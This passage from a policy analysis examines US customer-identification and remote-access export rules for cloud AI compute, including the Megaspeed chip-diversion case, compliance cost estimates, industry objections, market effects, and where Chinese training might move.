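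If some of the chips went to China, the duty already existed. In that case, part of the problem was that nobody combined the available information. Aivres had the orders, the landlords had the electricity readings, Apex had the contracts, and Supermicro may have had the shipping records. A customer check by any one of these companies would have helped, but it might have found only a Singaporean director and a plausible story about cloud services.

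From the middle of 2025, the failure was mostly one of enforcement rather than a shortage of information. By then BIS was suspicious enough to send agents, Nvidia had stopped selling and Singapore's police had impounded Huang's passport. BIS could have warned other suppliers privately, as it had when it wrote to Nvidia about licences for Chinese subsidiaries, without publishing anything that might disrupt the criminal case. A letter to Aivres in June 2025 would have arrived before the order for 249 racks.

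## What the duties cost and whether training moves elsewhere

Any of Megaspeed's suppliers could have asked more questions, but asking costs money, and a customer that dislikes the questions can look for a seller that doesn't ask. According to Friedman, in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*, cloud companies raised both problems in 2024, when BIS received nearly 500 comments on its customer-identification proposal.

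### The official estimate and the industry's

The Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that the proposal would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mostly because the department didn't know how many resellers the rule would cover. The cost per firm varies much less, from roughly $13,500 to $93,500 a year.

The department assumed that a manager would take about 20 minutes to check each new account, at a cost of $39, and 80 hours to design the programme. In its high estimate, firms would spend slightly more on updating their written programmes ($72.8 million) than on checking customers ($71.5 million).

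The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, thought this was far too low. One member estimated that a small provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up the checks. The coalition also cited a 2022 survey in which global banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. In its high estimate, the department assumes about 1.8 million new accounts a year, so at those prices the reviews alone would cost between $0.9 billion and $8.3 billion a year.

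That is probably much too high, because a bank reviewing a multinational company does far more work than a provider checking someone who wants one server. But $39 is hard to believe for a customer like Meridian, whose owner owns it through companies in Dubai and Shenzhen.

The high compute threshold that Egan and Heim proposed would remove most of this cost. A provider with a dozen covered customers would pay $54,000 for reviews at the banks' highest price. Even a $100,000 investigation of a customer renting 760 H100s would be about 0.3 percent of the roughly $33 million the customer pays each year.

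The $1 million set-up cost is harder to dismiss, because a small provider pays it however few customers it has. The department considered exempting small firms but decided against it, reasoning that attackers could use even a small provider. That makes sense for hacking, which may take only one rented server, but a firm with 80 chips can't host a large training run. BSA (2024), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, asked the department to write separate rules for hacking and AI. Separate rules could have exempted small providers from the AI duties while still holding them to the hacking ones.

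The proposal offered some relief. A reseller could adopt its supplier's identification programme, and a provider with good systems for detecting abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes work on a version of this exemption that a consortium of providers could share. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, objected that the department could withdraw an exemption at any time, without notice or appeal. Relying on one would be risky for a small firm.

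### Personal data, trade secrets and foreign customers

CCIA argued that a provider can't know which customers are foreign until it has checked all of them, so a rule about foreigners would lead providers to collect Americans' personal data too. European law requires companies to collect as little personal data as they can, while the proposal would have led them to collect more. CCIA also feared that other governments would copy the rule and use it to find dissidents and journalists. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) adds that large stores of identity data attract hackers and government demands.

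These are good objections to the BIS proposal as written, which covered anyone who rented a server. They are much weaker against checks on large training runs, because journalists don't rent 48,000 H100s. The provider would hold identity documents for the directors and owners of a few dozen companies, and it already keeps their usage records for billing. BSA wanted to cut how long providers keep customer records from two years to 90 days. That would suit ordinary accounts, but if investigators traced a harmful model a year after its training, the provider would already have deleted the customer's records.

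BSA accepted that customer checks can play "an important role" if they focus on the most capable models, and suggested applying the AI reporting duty at 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Egan supported the same threshold, so the industry and the researchers were closer on this point than the tone of the comments suggests.

They disagreed about who should report. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars cloud providers from giving the government information about a customer without legal process such as a warrant. BSA and the Global Network Initiative said that making providers report training runs would conflict with the act. BSA proposed requiring customers to report their own runs. That would avoid the conflict, but the government would lose the independent record that is the main reason for involving providers. Congress could instead add an exception to the act.

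A high threshold doesn't protect trade secrets and may make the problem worse, because the few customers above it are the ones whose plans are most valuable to rivals. A report giving the size and dates of a run would reveal a lot about a developer's next model. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also called ownership information highly sensitive, which is true for a start-up that hasn't announced its new investors. The government would have to keep the reports confidential, which is a concern because agencies have lost data before.

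Foreign customers may worry less about proving their identity than about what the US government will do with the information. A German company training a large model might prefer a provider that doesn't report to the US government and can't be ordered by it to cut the company off. In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and other groups, including Japanese and German industry bodies, asked the department to consider limiting the AI reports to countries of concern. That would reassure allies, but it would also exempt a dangerous training run by a German company or by a front company registered in Germany.

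### The market after 19 November

The remote access rule is a first test of what happens when a government makes some customers harder to serve. The rule requires a licence, not just an identity check, and some chip sellers went further by refusing to supply any neocloud that had Chinese tenants.

Within a week, sellers were offering thousands of B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), which recounts CNBC's reporting. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, said the rule had directly caused the surge. Two other people said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

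The hourly price of renting a B300 also fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The figures come from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing power. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, said Asian neoclouds with Chinese customers such as Tencent had spare capacity and were trying to sell it to American buyers.

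The rule can't explain all of this, because Jain also said prices had been falling during October, before BIS announced the rule. Even after the drop, a B300 cost 58 percent more to rent than a year earlier. Investors were already worried in October about neoclouds that were borrowing heavily, according to The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*. Two days before the rule took effect, EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reported that slower revenue growth at AI companies and tighter financing had lowered expectations for chip spending. To isolate the rule's effect, an analyst would need daily prices and separate figures for Asia and the United States.

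SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At $7.19 an hour, that sum would rent about 200,000 B300s for a year. But the count doesn't separate delays from cancellations, and delayed deals may still go ahead once BIS grants a licence. Nanos and colleagues add that Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told South-east Asian customers they can't ship servers already on order, and that banks have put related loans on hold. Some of those orders may not have involved Chinese tenants, since most shipments to four countries in the region now need a licence whoever the tenants are.

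It is also too early to count departures, because goods in transit on 19 November have until 21 December to arrive and existing Chinese tenants can stay until 17 February without a licence. For now, customers who can still rent B300s are paying less, while operators and their lenders bear much of the cost. Data centres in the region have received $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026).

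Garcia Herrero, an economist, estimates that 32 percent of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share would be 63 percent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese, which means outsiders don't know who uses nearly a third of the capacity.

Stan reports that China has threatened countermeasures. Garcia Herrero notes that China dominates the supply of rare earths and that its trade truce with the United States ends on 10 January. If China restricted those exports, the rule could cost manufacturers that have never rented an AI chip more than it costs any data centre.

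### Where the training could go

Computing power rented abroad makes up about 23 percent of China's total in 2026, according to an Institute for Progress estimate that Garcia Herrero cites. If Chinese developers lost all of it, those that rent most of their computing power abroad would lose a much larger share of their capacity.

| Route | What it costs the developer | Who could still check the run |
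|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips at home | Roughly 2 to 4 times as many chips for the same speed | Chinese authorities |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | Grey-market prices and an unreliable supply | Chinese authorities, if they want to |
| A provider in a country without checks | Possibly a higher price or a less reliable provider | The host government, if it asks |
| Many small providers | Slow links between sites, so mostly small runs | Each provider, for its own part |

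**Chinese chips.** Garcia Herrero writes that leading chips from Huawei and Cambricon perform 55 to 75 percent below Nvidia's H100. A developer would therefore need about 2.2 to 4 Chinese chips to match each H100 (1 ÷ 0.45 to 1 ÷ 0.25). Matching Larkspur's 50,000 H100s would take 111,000 to 200,000, before counting the extra power and the time lost moving data among so many chips. The developer would also need a manufacturer to make them. SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer, has limited capacity, which phone and car companies also want, and foreign manufacturers such as TSMC now need an American licence to make chips designed in China.

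Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on cloud access partly to avoid this move to Chinese chips. The production shortage suggests that the move will be slow, but American providers cannot measure any training run that does move.

**Smuggled chips.** Stan reports that Nvidia chips are still on sale in Shenzhen, where one vendor said he also sells to Russians and Iranians. Some of the B300s that Asian data centres no longer want could end up there, since a seller in a hurry may not check the buyer carefully.

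A Chinese developer that moves its training from Malaysia to Finland is still subject to the remote access rule, which applies to the chips in any foreign country but not in the United States. Garcia Herrero thinks ByteDance's data centres in Finland may be covered, and deals in Japan are already under review.

An American customer-identification law would be easier to escape, because a foreign provider could offer the same Nvidia chips without checking customers' identities. But moving costs money. If a foreign provider charged Larkspur 10 percent more, its $350 million run would cost another $35 million. An honest company would be unlikely to pay that to avoid a few days of paperwork, so most customers who left because of the checks alone would have something to hide. The government would lose track of the runs it most wanted to monitor, though those developers would have fewer providers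 to choose from.

**Small providers.** Renting below the licence threshold at several unconnected sites works much better for answering users' requests than for training one large model. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to train at home and serve users from abroad. If so, foreign providers would have many Chinese customers but host almost none of their training.

### What other countries would have to agree to

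The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's complaint about foreign competitors would be much weaker if those competitors had the same duties. BSA asked the department to develop an international framework for reporting advanced models, and Egan and Heim also wanted common standards. The countries that host large clusters would need to use the same compute threshold and the same test of ownership, or customers would choose the country with the weakest rules. The rules would also have to cover clusters of Chinese chips, since otherwise a data centre in Malaysia could avoid the duties by replacing its Nvidia servers with Huawei's.

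Governments would need a shared office to add up their reports and catch a customer that splits its work across borders. If Meridian rented 700 chips in each of five countries, each government would see only a fifth of the total. European data-protection law would have to permit the transfer of owners' names, and developers would want a guarantee that the office wouldn't leak their plans to rivals or to another country's intelligence service. Governments that gain business from lax providers would need a reason to join, and access to the best chips is probably the only incentive strong enough.

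Even a complete set of provider checks would miss companies and governments that train on their own machines. To cover them, the agreement would need inspections of large data centres, including Chinese and American ones. China has no reason to help enforce a rule meant to keep computing power away from Chinese companies. It might consider a rule that applied the same threshold to everybody, because it would then receive reports on American training runs in exchange for reports on its own. The United States would also have to accept that exchange, and it doesn't currently require its cloud companies to report those runs even to their own government.
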